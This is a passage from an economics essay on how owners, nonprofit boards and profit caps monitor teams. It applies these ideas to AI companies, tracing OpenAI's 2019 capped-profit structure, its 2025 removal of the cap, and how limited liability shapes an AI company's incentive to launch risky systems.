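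Hiring another outsider to take the forfeited output from a dishonest owner would restart the regress of oversight, because the new outsider would profit from the team's failure and might pay the owner or a worker to cause it.

### What could keep the owner honest

The economist Martin Gaynor replied in 1989 that the workers could discipline the owner themselves. Without bad luck, an output below 2 proves that somebody held back. If the workers can see the output, they can dismiss the owner whenever the team misses its target. An owner who expects this will not offer bribes.

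According to 鵜野, Hammond and Miller answered that workers with this much power could also demand the forfeited output back, which would destroy the threat that made them work. They added that workers in most firms can't dismiss their boss, may not be able to read the accounts and can't easily tell sabotage from an ordinary breakdown.

Gaynor also suggested paying the owner a fixed fee. An owner on a fixed fee gains nothing from failure, but has little reason to do the job well. Somebody else must also receive the forfeited output. Giving it to a charity would just shift the temptation to the charity, which would gain when the team failed.

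Reputation can restrain the owner only if an honest owner earns something. When wages take the whole output, an owner caught cheating has no future income to lose. Suppose instead that wages are 0.9 each, so the owner keeps 0.2 in each round of work. By bribing Ann to stop at 0.99, the owner could keep up to 1.1 once, a gain of 0.9. If workers then refused to deal with the owner again, the lost income would outweigh this gain after five rounds. Gaynor hoped that rival owners would also keep the incumbent honest by offering to do the job for less. But such offers would reduce an honest owner's income, and with it the amount an owner would lose by getting caught.

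Hammond and Miller objected that an owner who will retire after a known round can safely cheat in that round. Workers who foresee this will dismiss the owner one round earlier, which makes that round the last, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An owner who can sell the business has more reason to stay honest to the end, because a good reputation raises the sale price if buyers can tell whether it is deserved.

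Repeated dealing can even make the outside owner unnecessary. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) lists repeated dealing and the budget breaker as standard remedies for moral hazard. Suppose Ann and Ben share equally, and each puts in an effort of 1 only as long as the other has always done so. If Ann drops to 1/2, she gains 0.125 in that round but loses 0.125 in every later round, because both go back to 1/2. Reasonably patient workers who expect to go on together will therefore keep putting in 1. Luck makes it hard to judge effort from any single round, but Rasmusen points out that it would largely average out over fifty rounds.

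Competition for workers gives the owner another reason to keep promises. Holmstrom argued in 1999 that a firm has limited power to exploit its workers because they can leave at will. Being able to leave protects workers against an owner known to cheat. It does little for Ben, who learns of the deal only after doing the work, if at all, or for anyone whose skills suit only one firm.

Better information about effort removes the need for group penalties. Holmstrom's 1999 article shows that a second measure is useful unless it only repeats information already in the output. Suppose Ann and Ben can also see e₁ + 2e₂. If output is 1.5 and this second figure is 2, Ben's effort must be 0.5 and Ann's 1. The team can then pay each of them for their own effort and hand out the whole output, so nobody profits from failure. This deals with shirking by the workers, but it prevents self-dealing by the owner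 only if the workers can check the measurement, since an owner who controls it can still accuse Ben falsely.

Falaschetti and Miller (2001), in *Constraining Leviathan*, suggest dividing the owner's role among many people. If ten thousand shareholders would split the proceeds of a bribe, none of them has much reason to arrange one. The same free riding makes scattered shareholders poor monitors. Dividing the role also helps little if the shareholders delegate to a manager whose own bonus rises when the workers miss theirs. And none of these remedies does much against overreach, because the people it hurts may have no dealings with the firm to break off.

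### The boat pullers

The workers can also be the owners. In *The Contractual Nature of the Firm*, Cheung (1983) tells of Chinese riverboat pullers who agreed to hire a man to whip them. Cheung's point was that even if every puller were honest, measuring each one's contribution would cost too much, so the group needed somebody to judge. In a fuller version that Cheung also told, an American passenger on the Yangtze demands that the whipping stop. The captain replies that nothing can be done, because the pullers own the right to tow boats over that stretch of water and hired the overseer themselves.

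If the pullers pay the overseer a wage and keep the rest of the towing fee, he has no claim on anything they forfeit and so no reason to make them fail. They still have to make sure he does his job, but they can feel the whip, see how fast the boat is moving and hire someone else.

This is only an anecdote. *Incentives matter* (2008), a blog post that quotes Cheung's passage, asks whether anyone knows if it is true. *Did Chinese laborers on the Yangtze pay someone to whip them* (2022) says there is no evidence for the story and that people keep embellishing it. The arrangement is plausible, though. Partners in a law firm who hire an office manager to chase them for their time sheets have a similar arrangement.

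## The case for a monitor who takes no profit

The riverboat pullers in Cheung's story were their own residual claimants, but some organisations have no residual claimant. A nonprofit can earn more than it spends and can pay its staff well, but a rule called the nondistribution constraint forbids it to pay the surplus to those who control it. It has to keep the surplus or spend it on its work.

The diamond trade shows why people might want a monitor who takes no profit. Few buyers can judge a stone, so a laboratory could make money by grading sellers' diamonds too highly. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, point out that the Gemological Institute of America, which does this grading, is a nonprofit. They presume that this is partly to assure buyers that it has little to gain from corruption. Buyers trust the institute more because the people who run it can't keep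 its profit, whereas Alchian and Demsetz wanted the monitor to keep it.

### When buyers cannot check what they get

The law professor Henry Hansmann made the general argument in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). An owner who keeps the profit has a reason to make the team work, but also a reason to give customers less than they paid for. Customers who notice can go elsewhere. Hansmann thought nonprofits had an advantage where customers can't easily judge or bargain over what they are buying, which is known as contract failure. Hwang and Lund's *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025) gives hospitals, nursing homes and education as the standard cases. A patient in an emergency can't compare hospitals, but knows that a nonprofit one isn't cutting care to pay shareholders.

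Glaeser and Shleifer mention evidence that for-profit nursing homes used more sedatives than nonprofit ones. Sedatives are a cheap way to keep patients calm, and a visiting relative might not be able to tell a contented patient from a drugged one. Donors know even less. Someone who pays for meals in a distant country never sees them, seldom has a clear contract and can't take the money back. If the charity had an owner, the owner could serve fewer meals and keep the money saved.

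But contract failure can't explain every nonprofit. Hwang and Lund point out that nonprofits control the brewer Carlsberg, the chocolate maker Hershey and the furniture company IKEA, whose customers can judge the products well. Tax may explain some other nonprofits. Glaeser doubts that America would have such a thriving nonprofit sector if donors couldn't deduct their gifts.

### Protecting donors from owners

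Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, applied similar reasoning to the residual claim. When donations pay for part of an organisation's work, they also make up part of any surplus. A contract could limit how much of this surplus the residual claimants may take, but Fama and Jensen thought such a limit was unlikely to reassure donors. A nonprofit avoids the problem because nobody holds a saleable right to its surplus.

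Its managers can still waste the money or take it for themselves. Fama and Jensen's remedy starts by dividing a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out, and measuring the results so that the people responsible can be rewarded or punished. A shopkeeper can do all four because the shopkeeper pays for any mistakes. If the people who propose and carry out decisions don't bear much of the cost of mistakes, other people should approve the decisions and check the results. Accountants apply the same principle when they advise that the clerk who sends out bills should not also record the payments. In a small theatre company, the artistic director may choose the performers and make most of the decisions, but a board chooses the director and evaluates the work.

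A monitor who takes no profit is a real alternative to the classical owner, who holds both the power and the profit. This arrangement relies on dividing the power among people who might not collude.

A nonprofit's board has to be especially independent, because no outsider can buy the organisation and replace its managers. Fama and Jensen observed that few managers have votes on such boards, and that most members are substantial donors who serve without pay. Their continuing gifts show other donors that they take the job seriously. The Roman Catholic Church was the only donor-funded nonprofit Fama and Jensen knew of without such a board, but they argued that a priest's vows partly make up for this. A priest without a family has less reason to divert donations, and his future depends on the Church's survival because his training is useful mainly within it.

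Fama and Jensen's evidence is mostly that organisations with these features are common and have survived. This is weaker than evidence that their boards monitor well, especially since tax privileges also help nonprofits survive.

### Why a selfish founder might give up the profit

Glaeser and Shleifer explain why even a founder who cares about money might choose nonprofit status. In their model, the founder chooses the status, sells one unit of a good, and only then decides how good to make it. Buyers can't sue over poor quality because a court can't verify it. They do, however, correctly predict the quality q and pay a price of

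P = z − m(q* − q).

Here z is the price of a good of standard quality q*, and m is what each missing unit of quality is worth to buyers. Quality costs c(q) to produce. If quality falls short of the standard, the founder also loses b(q* − q) through a damaged reputation or a bad conscience. The founder of a for-profit takes the surplus in cash. The founder of a nonprofit has to take it in perquisites, such as better offices and longer holidays, and values a dollar's worth of them at δ dollars, where δ is less than 1.

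The founder already has the buyer's money when choosing the quality. In a for-profit, the founder improves the good until a little more quality would cost as much as the damage to reputation or conscience that it prevents, so c′(q_f) = b. In a nonprofit, each dollar saved by cutting quality is worth only δ to the founder. The condition becomes δc′(q_n) = b, which gives a higher quality. The founder does better with a nonprofit if

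(b + m)(q_n − q_f) − [c(q_n) − c(q_f)] > (1 − δ)[z − m(q* − q_n) − c(q_n)].

The left side is what a for-profit would gain if buyers believed its promise to deliver the higher quality. The right side is what the founder loses by taking the surplus in perquisites instead of cash.

For example, if c(q) = q²/2, b = 1, δ = ½, m = 3 and q* = 2, the for-profit produces a quality of 1 and the nonprofit a quality of 2.

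| | For-profit, z = 6 | Nonprofit, z = 6 | For-profit, z = 10 | Nonprofit, z = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 3 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Cost of production | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Surplus | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Worth of surplus to founder | 2.5 | 2 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Loss of reputation or conscience | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Founder's total | 1.5 | 2 | 5.5 | 4 |

The left side of the inequality is 2.5 at both prices, while the right side is 2 when z = 6 and 4 when z = 10. The founder prefers a nonprofit only when z is below 7, because at higher prices it means giving up too much surplus. Glaeser and Shleifer therefore expected very profitable firms to avoid nonprofit status, which suggests that an AI company that does well will come under pressure to give up that status.

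The promise is also worthless if the founder can collect the high price and then turn the nonprofit into a for-profit. Glaeser and Shleifer thought the law made this hard enough that the promise was fairly credible, although some American hospitals had done it.

In the model, if the founder has neither a conscience nor a reputation to lose, b is zero and both kinds of firm produce the worst quality they can. The nondistribution constraint reduces the reward for cheating, but something else has to make the founder want to do the job well. Glaeser and Shleifer also assume that b is the same in both kinds of firm. If b were only 0.5 in the nonprofit, perhaps because its manager has no shares that would fall in value after a scandal, the nonprofit would produce a quality of 1, no better than the for-profit.

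*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), a recent critique, concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profit firms, and that it is a mistake to compare what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain from cheating. That comparison can mislead because a manager who gains less from cheating will still cheat if he stands to lose even less by getting caught.

### Strong rewards and unmeasured work

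In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom give another reason to avoid strong financial incentives. They begin with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a fixed salary can be best even when some of the work can be measured well and people respond strongly to money.

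They prove this for a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can see whether the builder finishes on time but not how much care he takes, and a job done without any care is worthless. The builder is happy to work up to ten hours a day and, on a fixed wage, will divide them however the homeowner asks. If the value of a day's work is the hours spent on care multiplied by the hours spent on speed, five hours of each produce 25. But if the homeowner adds even a small bonus for speed, an hour of speed earns more than an hour of care, so the builder puts every hour into speed and produces nothing of value.

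The result is so extreme because an hour is equally tiring whichever task the builder spends it on. In a more general version, where the worker does some of the unmeasured task anyway and doesn't mind risk, the best rate of bonus for the measured task is

α = B₁ − B₂(C₁₂/C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much harder one task gets as the worker does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how much harder the unmeasured task gets as the worker does more of it. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.6, the tasks compete for the worker's energy and the bonus should be 0.4. If the ratio is −0.6 instead, doing one task makes the other easier and the bonus should be 1.6.

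Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument applies naturally to AI safety work, though they were not writing about AI. An AI company can count its revenue and users exactly, but safety is much harder to measure. Anthropic wrote on its Alignment Science Blog that its measurements of whether models behave as intended focused on "relatively surface-level properties". It thought these measurements sufficient for chatbots, but not for future systems working in circumstances that nobody can anticipate. *Who Aligns the Alignment Researchers*, a forum post, argues that incentives lead AI organisations to make systems more capable rather than align them. If so, the person who decides whether a model is safe to release should perhaps have a salary and no shares. This inference is weaker where capability and alignment work help each other. For instance, a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer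 and easier to sell.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory sometimes supports ownership. If workers on piece rates neglect their machines, letting them own the machines makes them bear the cost of neglect, so the employer can keep the piece rates. The fast-food industry seems to fit this. Franchisees, who benefit if their restaurant gains value, paid royalties of at most 10 per cent and kept the rest of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. Ownership could balance the incentives of an AI company's chief executive in the same way if unsafe work reduced the company's value by as much as the harm it caused. It can't when much of the harm falls on strangers who never receive compensation.

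Another remedy is to give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A company could pay its sales staff by commission and its safety staff by salary. But someone above both groups still has to decide how many people and computers each group gets. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) analyses a manager whose only task is to allocate resources, so this remedy does not apply. In its model, the employer keeps strong incentives where they work best instead of weakening all of them. Abolishing the profit motive is therefore only one response to poor measurement.

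### Is a cautious laboratory a place for shirking?

Alchian and Demsetz made the case against nonprofits in their 1972 paper. An owner who improves a firm can sell it for more, but nobody can sell a nonprofit this way, so nobody profits from rescuing a badly run one. The same is true of mutuals, which belong to their customers. Alchian and Demsetz concluded that "one should, therefore, find greater shirking in nonprofit, mutually owned enterprises".

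This slackness could cost donors more than an owner's profit would, a point *Agents Without Principals* makes about organisations that become inefficient or spend money on activities their patrons wouldn't want to pay for. If a for-profit pays its owners 10 out of every 100 it receives and a nonprofit wastes 15, the for-profit delivers more.

Alchian and Demsetz added that nonprofits are especially suitable where more shirking is desirable, and where it is less desirable for an organisation to change what it does in response to the market. An AI laboratory might be a case where more shirking is desirable. A company that releases a model before its rivals gets the revenue, while other people bear part of the risk. It may therefore move faster than is good for everyone, and a monitor with less interest in profit might slow it down.

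The second part of the remark fits such a laboratory better than the first. People who want it to be cautious want it to ignore some of what the market rewards, but they don't want it to be lazy. The nondistribution constraint doesn't distinguish between a team that delays a release for three months to run more tests and one that shirks by skipping the tests and going home early. It weakens the incentive to rush, but also the incentive to hire good testers, read their reports and dismiss a careless manager. A slack nonprofit might release its models later than a for-profit would and still test them badly.

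Glaeser and Shleifer's argument also doesn't extend easily to outsiders. Their founder chooses nonprofit status because buyers pay more for quality they can't see. People who never buy a model pay nothing for its safety, even if an unsafe one might harm them. If buyers don't care about the hidden quality (m = 0), the founder in the example prefers a for-profit whenever z covers the cost of standard quality. Protecting outsiders then depends on founders or donors who care about them.

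### The regress returns

A monitor who takes no profit has one less temptation, but also one less reason to pay attention. If a nonprofit wastes 10 million dollars, its board members lose none of their own money, although some of their past gifts will have achieved less. They often choose their own successors, and no shareholder can vote them out. Somebody therefore has to monitor the board, and that person will have no profit at stake either.

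Donors can do some of this by refusing to give more. But that threat works only on an organisation that needs donations, and an AI company may get nearly all its money from customers and investors. Fama and Jensen's confidence in boards of continuing donors may not extend to such a company.

Hwang and Lund suggest that a sense of purpose can replace monitoring by shareholders. A clear purpose gives managers a goal, motivates staff and gives stakeholders a standard to enforce. In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, purpose raises b, which the nondistribution constraint can't do by itself. But outsiders can't easily check how sincerely people hold a purpose, so relying on it comes close to Hurwicz's first solution, a final authority whom people trust.

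Glaeser and Shleifer point out that choosing nonprofit status can itself show that a founder cares more about quality than about money, since someone who mainly wanted money would give up too much of it. The choice is weaker evidence that a founder doesn't want power, because a nonprofit can provide control of an important technology as well as a company can. A founder who wants power might value that perquisite as highly as cash. In the model, δ would then be 1, and the nonprofit would produce the same quality as the for-profit.

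## The case for capping the profit, and why OpenAI dropped its cap

A nonprofit can't sell shares, so it has to rely on donations, loans and whatever it earns. In 2019 OpenAI tried a compromise that lasted six years. It set up a company that capped its investors' returns, with any excess going to a nonprofit.

### The terms of 2019

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Its leaders later concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing and staff. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which the nonprofit's board would control (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees would be limited partners, who share in the profit but don't run the business.

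The cap applied to employees as well as investors. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The first round raised more than $100 million, so those investors could collect more than $10 billion before any of the return on their stakes went to the nonprofit.

OpenAI negotiated different caps with other partners in advance and expected later investors to accept lower multiples as it made progress. Microsoft, which invested 1 billion dollars in July 2019, was not part of the 100-fold round, according to Fortune (2019). A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, collects what became public later. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", apparently referring to new investors. In 2023 two publications reported that the cap would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025,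 but OpenAI never acknowledged this. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would reach about 250-fold after five years and 620-fold after ten.

Other rules supported the cap. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the company at one time, and those who did could not vote on payouts to investors and employees. All partners also signed an agreement that OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result.

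The 2019 post presented the cap as a way to raise money while ensuring that most of the value went to everyone. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter opposing OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes Altman recalling a remark from the time that not enough would happen at a nonprofit and too much at a for-profit. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, says the cap would also remove the incentive to "capture value without bound" and to risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. A cap can share a windfall well but restrain a company's conduct badly, or the reverse.

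### What a cap does to an owner's choices

Suppose an investor owns a share s of a company worth V and can receive at most C. The investor's payoff is the smaller of sV and C. With a 10 per cent share and a cap of 1,000, the investor gains 100 when the company's value rises from 8,000 to 9,000, but nothing when it rises from 11,000 to 12,000. If managers then waste the extra 1,000, the investor loses nothing. Alchian and Demsetz relied on the monitor being careful because neglect would cost it money. Past the cap, the investor no longer has this incentive, even though the company has the most to waste.

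A cap may make an investor who has not yet reached it more cautious. Suppose a safe plan would leave the investor with 900 for certain, while a gamble offers an even chance of 1,800 or 200. Without a cap, the gamble is worth 1,000 on average, so an investor who cares only about the average takes it. A cap of 1,000 reduces the good outcome to 1,000, so the gamble is worth only 600 on average and the investor chooses the safe plan.

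If the gamble affects nobody else, refusing it wastes 100 on average. If the bad outcome would also do 500 of damage to strangers, the average harm to them is 250, and refusing the gamble saves a net 150 on average. The capped investor refuses in both cases because the strangers' losses don't enter the calculation, so a cap discourages large bets whether or not they are harmful.

A low cap can also offset the effect of limited liability. The owner who had put 10 into a firm and borrowed 90 preferred a one-in-four chance of keeping 210 to a certain 20. A cap of five times the investment would limit the gamble's payoff to 50, making it worth 12.5 on average, so the owner would choose the certain 20. With any cap above eight times the investment, the gamble is worth more than 20 again. OpenAI's first cap, at 100 times, would not change this owner's choice and was too high to discourage any but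 the most extreme bets. The single-digit caps that Altman mentioned could have had more effect.

The excess also has to go to somebody, and that recipient may want to gamble. Suppose the nonprofit gets everything above 1,000 and nothing below it:

| | Safe plan | Gamble, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Investor without a cap | 900 | 1,000 |
| Investor with a cap of 1,000 | 900 | 600 |
| Nonprofit that receives the excess | 0 | 400 |

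OpenAI's nonprofit was close to this position. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites reporting that the nonprofit held about 2 per cent of the company, in addition to its right to returns above the cap. Its directors could not keep the money and had a legal duty to the mission. But a board that wanted as much as possible for good causes had a financial reason to take risks that its capped investors would refuse.

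### Taking the gains in other forms

*Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money* (Alchian and Kessel, 1962), published ten years before Alchian's paper with Demsetz, argues that people who can't take more money out of a company may take other benefits instead. It studies businesses such as electricity companies and railways, which the state protected from competition but allowed to earn only a limited return. Once such a company reaches its limit, saving another dollar adds nothing to what its owners may keep, so inefficiency becomes "a free good". Managers can spend the dollar on thick rugs, congenial staff, longer holidays or civic projects that raise their standing. Alchian and Kessel attributed this behavior to the limit, which meant giving up less money for comfort and prestige, rather than to irrationality or an unusual fondness for luxury.

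The economist Gary Becker, commenting on the paper, illustrated the loss with a monopoly that could earn 10 a year. The government lets its owner take only 5 in cash, but Becker supposed that the owner could also get perquisites worth 3. The owner then has 8 instead of 10, because perquisites are a poor substitute for cash.

Alchian and Kessel's argument applies only when profits have reached the limit. A railway that is losing money has a full incentive to cut costs, and they expected utilities to become more careful during inflation, when costs rose faster than regulators let them raise prices. A distant 100-fold cap should therefore have done little to make OpenAI's managers wasteful in 2019. Alchian and Kessel also anticipated the caution in the gamble above. A utility that can keep only a limited gain but must bear any losses from building too much will tend to wait until demand is certain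 before expanding.

They tested one of their predictions. If limited profits make it cheaper to indulge a prejudice, profit-limited industries should employ fewer people from disliked minorities. In a sample of 352 Harvard Business School graduates, 36 per cent were Jewish. Among those working in the profit-limited industries (transport, communications, utilities and finance), under 18 per cent were Jewish, compared with over 41 per cent in other industries. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 2,000 times. But the industries probably differed in other ways, such as their customers' prejudices, so this is weak evidence that limited profits were the cause.

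The person who controls an AI company may want influence more than office perks. Suppose a chief executive who owns a tenth of the shares could spend $100 of the company's money on political influence that is worth $8 to the executive personally. Without a cap, the spending costs the executive $10 in lost profit, so it isn't worthwhile. Past the cap, it costs the executive nothing, because the executive wouldn't have received any of that profit. A profit cap does not limit power, which is a private benefit of control, and may encourage a controller to seek more of it.

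While profit is above the cap, this executive also loses nothing by delaying a release for more safety tests, even if the delay costs the company 100. The cap means that a conscientious executive and a power-hungry one both lose less money by doing what they already wanted, so it matters more who controls the company.

### What capped insurers did

American health insurance is a modern test of how companies respond to limits on profit. Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, studied a rule in the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform. From 2011, insurers had to spend at least 80 per cent of premiums on medical claims in the individual and small-group markets, and 85 per cent in the large-group market. An insurer that collected 100 dollars from individual customers and paid 79 in claims had to refund them 1 dollar.

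The rule was supposed to reduce premiums, but it also weakened the incentive to control costs. An insurer already below the threshold would have to return whatever it saved by bargaining harder with a hospital, while still paying for the negotiators.

In the 2018 draft of the study, the researchers used annual data from 2005 to 2013 for each insurer in each state. They separated the insurers that had fallen short of the new threshold on average during the five years before the rule from those that already complied or were exempt. They then measured how much more the first group changed after 2011 than the second. This removes the effects of lasting differences between the groups and of events that affected both equally.

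In the individual market, the insurers that had fallen short were about 8 percentage points below the threshold on average. They raised the share of premiums spent on claims by 7.3 points relative to the comparison group, mostly by spending more on claims rather than charging less. Their claims rose by about 7 per cent more than expected from past trends and the comparison group, and the gap grew from 5 per cent in 2011 to 11 per cent in 2013. The best estimate for premiums was a fall of 2.5 per cent, too small to distinguish from no change. In the group market, claims rose by an imprecisely measured 2 per cent. Insurers may have cut administrative spending slightly, but too little to have met the rule just by relabelling those costs as claims. Zhao's later paper on the rule lists several other studies that found higher medical costs.

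The comparison is imperfect because other parts of the reform also took effect around 2011 and may have affected the two groups differently. Some of the increase in claims may also have paid for better coverage or more useful care, so it was not necessarily wasteful. Cicala and his co-authors therefore took no position on whether the rule did more good than harm.

The results support Alchian and Kessel's view that companies control costs less carefully when they can't keep the savings. They don't show managers enriching themselves or seeking power, since the extra money went on medical claims. The insurers also had an incentive to let costs rise that OpenAI's investors did not, because the rule limited their margin instead of their total profit. An insurer that could raise premiums along with its costs was allowed to keep more. With a 20 per cent margin, for example, it could keep 22 dollars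 of a 110 dollar premium, but only 20 dollars of a 100 dollar premium. OpenAI's cap was a fixed multiple of the original investment, so it didn't grow with costs.

There is therefore little reason to expect a cap like OpenAI's to make a company behave well. It can reduce the temptation to take reckless risks for a very large profit, but only for people whose returns are close to the cap, and it gives no one a financial reason to protect outsiders.

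### Why OpenAI dropped the cap

OpenAI needed far more capital than its leaders had expected. In a December post, OpenAI (2024) recalled a 2019 estimate that building AGI would take about 10 billion dollars. Major companies were now investing hundreds of billions in AI, and OpenAI argued that investors "need conventional equity" at that scale. It had recently raised 6.6 billion dollars. ITPro's *OpenAI is shifting to a for-profit corporate structure* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had promised those investors it would remove the cap within two years. Fortune (2024) suggested that the cap and the unusual structure may have deterred other investors.

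In May 2025 Altman gave a further reason in a letter to employees, which OpenAI (2025) published. He wrote that the capped structure had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". OpenAI would adopt a normal structure "where everyone has stock". He also wrote that serving everyone would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman thought more capital would also make mergers and acquisitions easier.

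The argument about competition isn't very convincing. If rivals prevent OpenAI from making an enormous profit, the nonprofit loses little when the cap disappears, but investors would also lose little by keeping it. Their objections suggest that they saw some chance of reaching the cap, and even a small chance could matter to them. A 1 in 100 chance of returning 500 times an investment is worth five times the investment on average. A 100-fold cap reduces that to the amount invested. Investors with single-digit caps had more reason to object, because an ordinary success could take them past the limit.

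The argument about capital is stronger. According to an OpenAI court filing quoted in Not for Private Gain, recent investors had insisted on the right to withhold some funding, or to get their money back with interest, if the company failed to simplify its capital structure. OpenAI had an interest in making this claim, but specific investment terms are better evidence than a general complaint about complexity.

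Capped shares still have value, but less than uncapped ones. The gamble described above is worth 1,000 to an uncapped investor and 600 to a capped one, so a company selling capped shares would have to sell two-thirds more of them to raise the same amount. OpenAI might have managed that when it needed 10 billion dollars, but it would have been much harder when it needed hundreds of billions and rivals were offering ordinary shares. "Investors won't supply enough" probably meant that they wouldn't at a price OpenAI would accept.

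Not for Private Gain argued for keeping the cap and using all profit above it directly for humanity's benefit. Its signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz and several former OpenAI employees. It argued that the structure was always meant to involve competitive disadvantages, because OpenAI's purpose was to make AGI benefit everyone, whether or not OpenAI built it.

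Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* (2025), accepted that new investors might need uncapped shares, but saw no reason to remove the caps on money that OpenAI already had. The need for capital doesn't directly explain removing those caps, since the earlier investors had already paid. But OpenAI may still have needed their cooperation. Fortune reported that OpenAI's final agreement with Microsoft lifted a restriction on raising capital that dated from their 2019 partnership. Removing the old caps may have been part of what OpenAI gave in return.

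### What the nonprofit gave up

OpenAI completed the change, which it called a recapitalisation, on 28 October 2025. All owners now hold the same type of stock, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control but gave up its claim to profits above the caps. In exchange it received a 26 per cent stake in the company and a warrant, which gives it a right to additional shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued the 26 per cent stake at about 130 billion dollars.

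Whether this was a good exchange depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. The old claims were hard to value. Levine (2025), in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*, called the ownership structure complicated, since different investors were entitled to different cash flows. Mowshowitz cites an earlier estimate by Levine that the caps would have allowed investors about 272 billion dollars in total. If investors took that amount first and the nonprofit received the rest, the two arrangements compare as follows, in billions of dollars:

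| Total for all owners | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 52 |
| 368 | 96 | 96 |
| 500 | 228 | 130 |
| 1,000 | 728 | 260 |
| 5,000 | 4,728 | 1,300 |

These figures are rough and leave out the warrant, the nonprofit's small stake below the caps and the money that OpenAI raised after the estimate. Mowshowitz thought 272 billion was too low. If the caps added up to 500 billion, the nonprofit would get the same amount under both arrangements at a total of about 676 billion, not 368 billion. With either figure, the nonprofit does better with ordinary shares if OpenAI is moderately successful, and much worse if it earns the kind of windfall the cap was meant to share.

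Mowshowitz estimated that the nonprofit lost more than 250 billion dollars, and plausibly more than 500 billion. Not for Private Gain was more cautious in November 2025 because OpenAI had not disclosed the details of the caps or the warrant. It considered the exchange a loss for the public unless the new holdings were worth about as much as the old claim, which it thought unlikely. It also warned that the warrant's 15-year deadline could lead the nonprofit to favour speed over caution. The old claim to profits above the caps also rewarded boldness, but it had no deadline.

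The cap was a sensible way to share a windfall. It took nothing from investors until they had made a very large return, and it reserved any profit beyond that for the public. Its weakness was that OpenAI and its investors could agree to remove it. Giving up profits beyond a hundredfold return cost investors little in 2019, when such profits were a remote possibility. As the company grew, the cap became more valuable to the public and more expensive for investors, whose money OpenAI needed.

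Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that "binding legal commitments" capped the profit, but OpenAI removed the caps less than two and a half years later. The public took no part in the negotiations. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities on its behalf, obtained concessions on safety and control but allowed the removal.

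## The objection that ownership does not protect outsiders

OpenAI's investors could bargain over the profit cap because the company needed their money. People outside a company usually have nothing to bargain with, and harm to them reduces the residual only if somebody makes the company pay for it. A residual claim that prevents shirking may even worsen overreach, because the same desire for profit that makes an owner dislike waste also makes them favor profitable risks, including risks that fall on other people.

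Suppose an AI company worth 200 billion dollars is deciding whether to launch a new system. There is a 90 per cent chance that the launch will add 100 billion to the company's value, and a 10 per cent chance that it will destroy the company and cost outsiders a further 5,000 billion. In billions of dollars:

| | Success (90%) | Failure (10%) | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried manager without shares | 0 | 0 | 0 |
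| Founder with 10 per cent | +10 | −20 | +7 |
| Sole owner | +100 | −200 | +70 |
| Outsiders | 0 | −5,000 | −500 |
| Everyone together | +100 | −5,200 | −430 |

The sole owner has the strongest incentive both to check that the engineers are working and to launch. The founder, whose 10 per cent is only an illustration, also wants to launch. Real owners may be more cautious, especially if most of their wealth is in one company. The figures also leave out the benefits of a successful system to its users beyond what they pay for it. Those benefits would have to exceed about 478 billion for the launch to be worthwhile for everyone together.

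A larger stake magnifies whatever incentive the company has. If the company had to pay for all the damage and had the money to do so, launching would lose it 430 on average. The founder would then expect to lose 43 and the sole owner 430, so the sole owner would have more reason to cancel the launch.

### An owner who cannot pay for the damage

This company can't pay 5,000 billion, because it was worth only 200 billion and the accident has destroyed it. Lawyers call people or companies "judgment proof" if they can't pay in full what a court orders. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed how this weakens the incentive to avoid harm. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that costs others $100,000 as if it cost $30,000, because that is the most they can lose. An electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of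 dollars of damage.

A law that made the AI company fully liable would therefore leave its average gain from the launch at 70 billion dollars. The launch would be unprofitable on average only if the company had more than 900 billion dollars of its own at risk, since a 10 per cent chance of losing 900 billion cancels a 90 per cent chance of gaining 100 billion.

Companies that can't pay for the harm they cause also take too little care. If care costs x, the probability of an accident is p(x) and the harm is ℓ, the best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)ℓ. At that level 1 + p′(x)ℓ = 0, so the last dollar spent on care prevents a dollar of expected harm. A risk-neutral company with assets y, worth less than ℓ, minimizes x + p(x)y instead.

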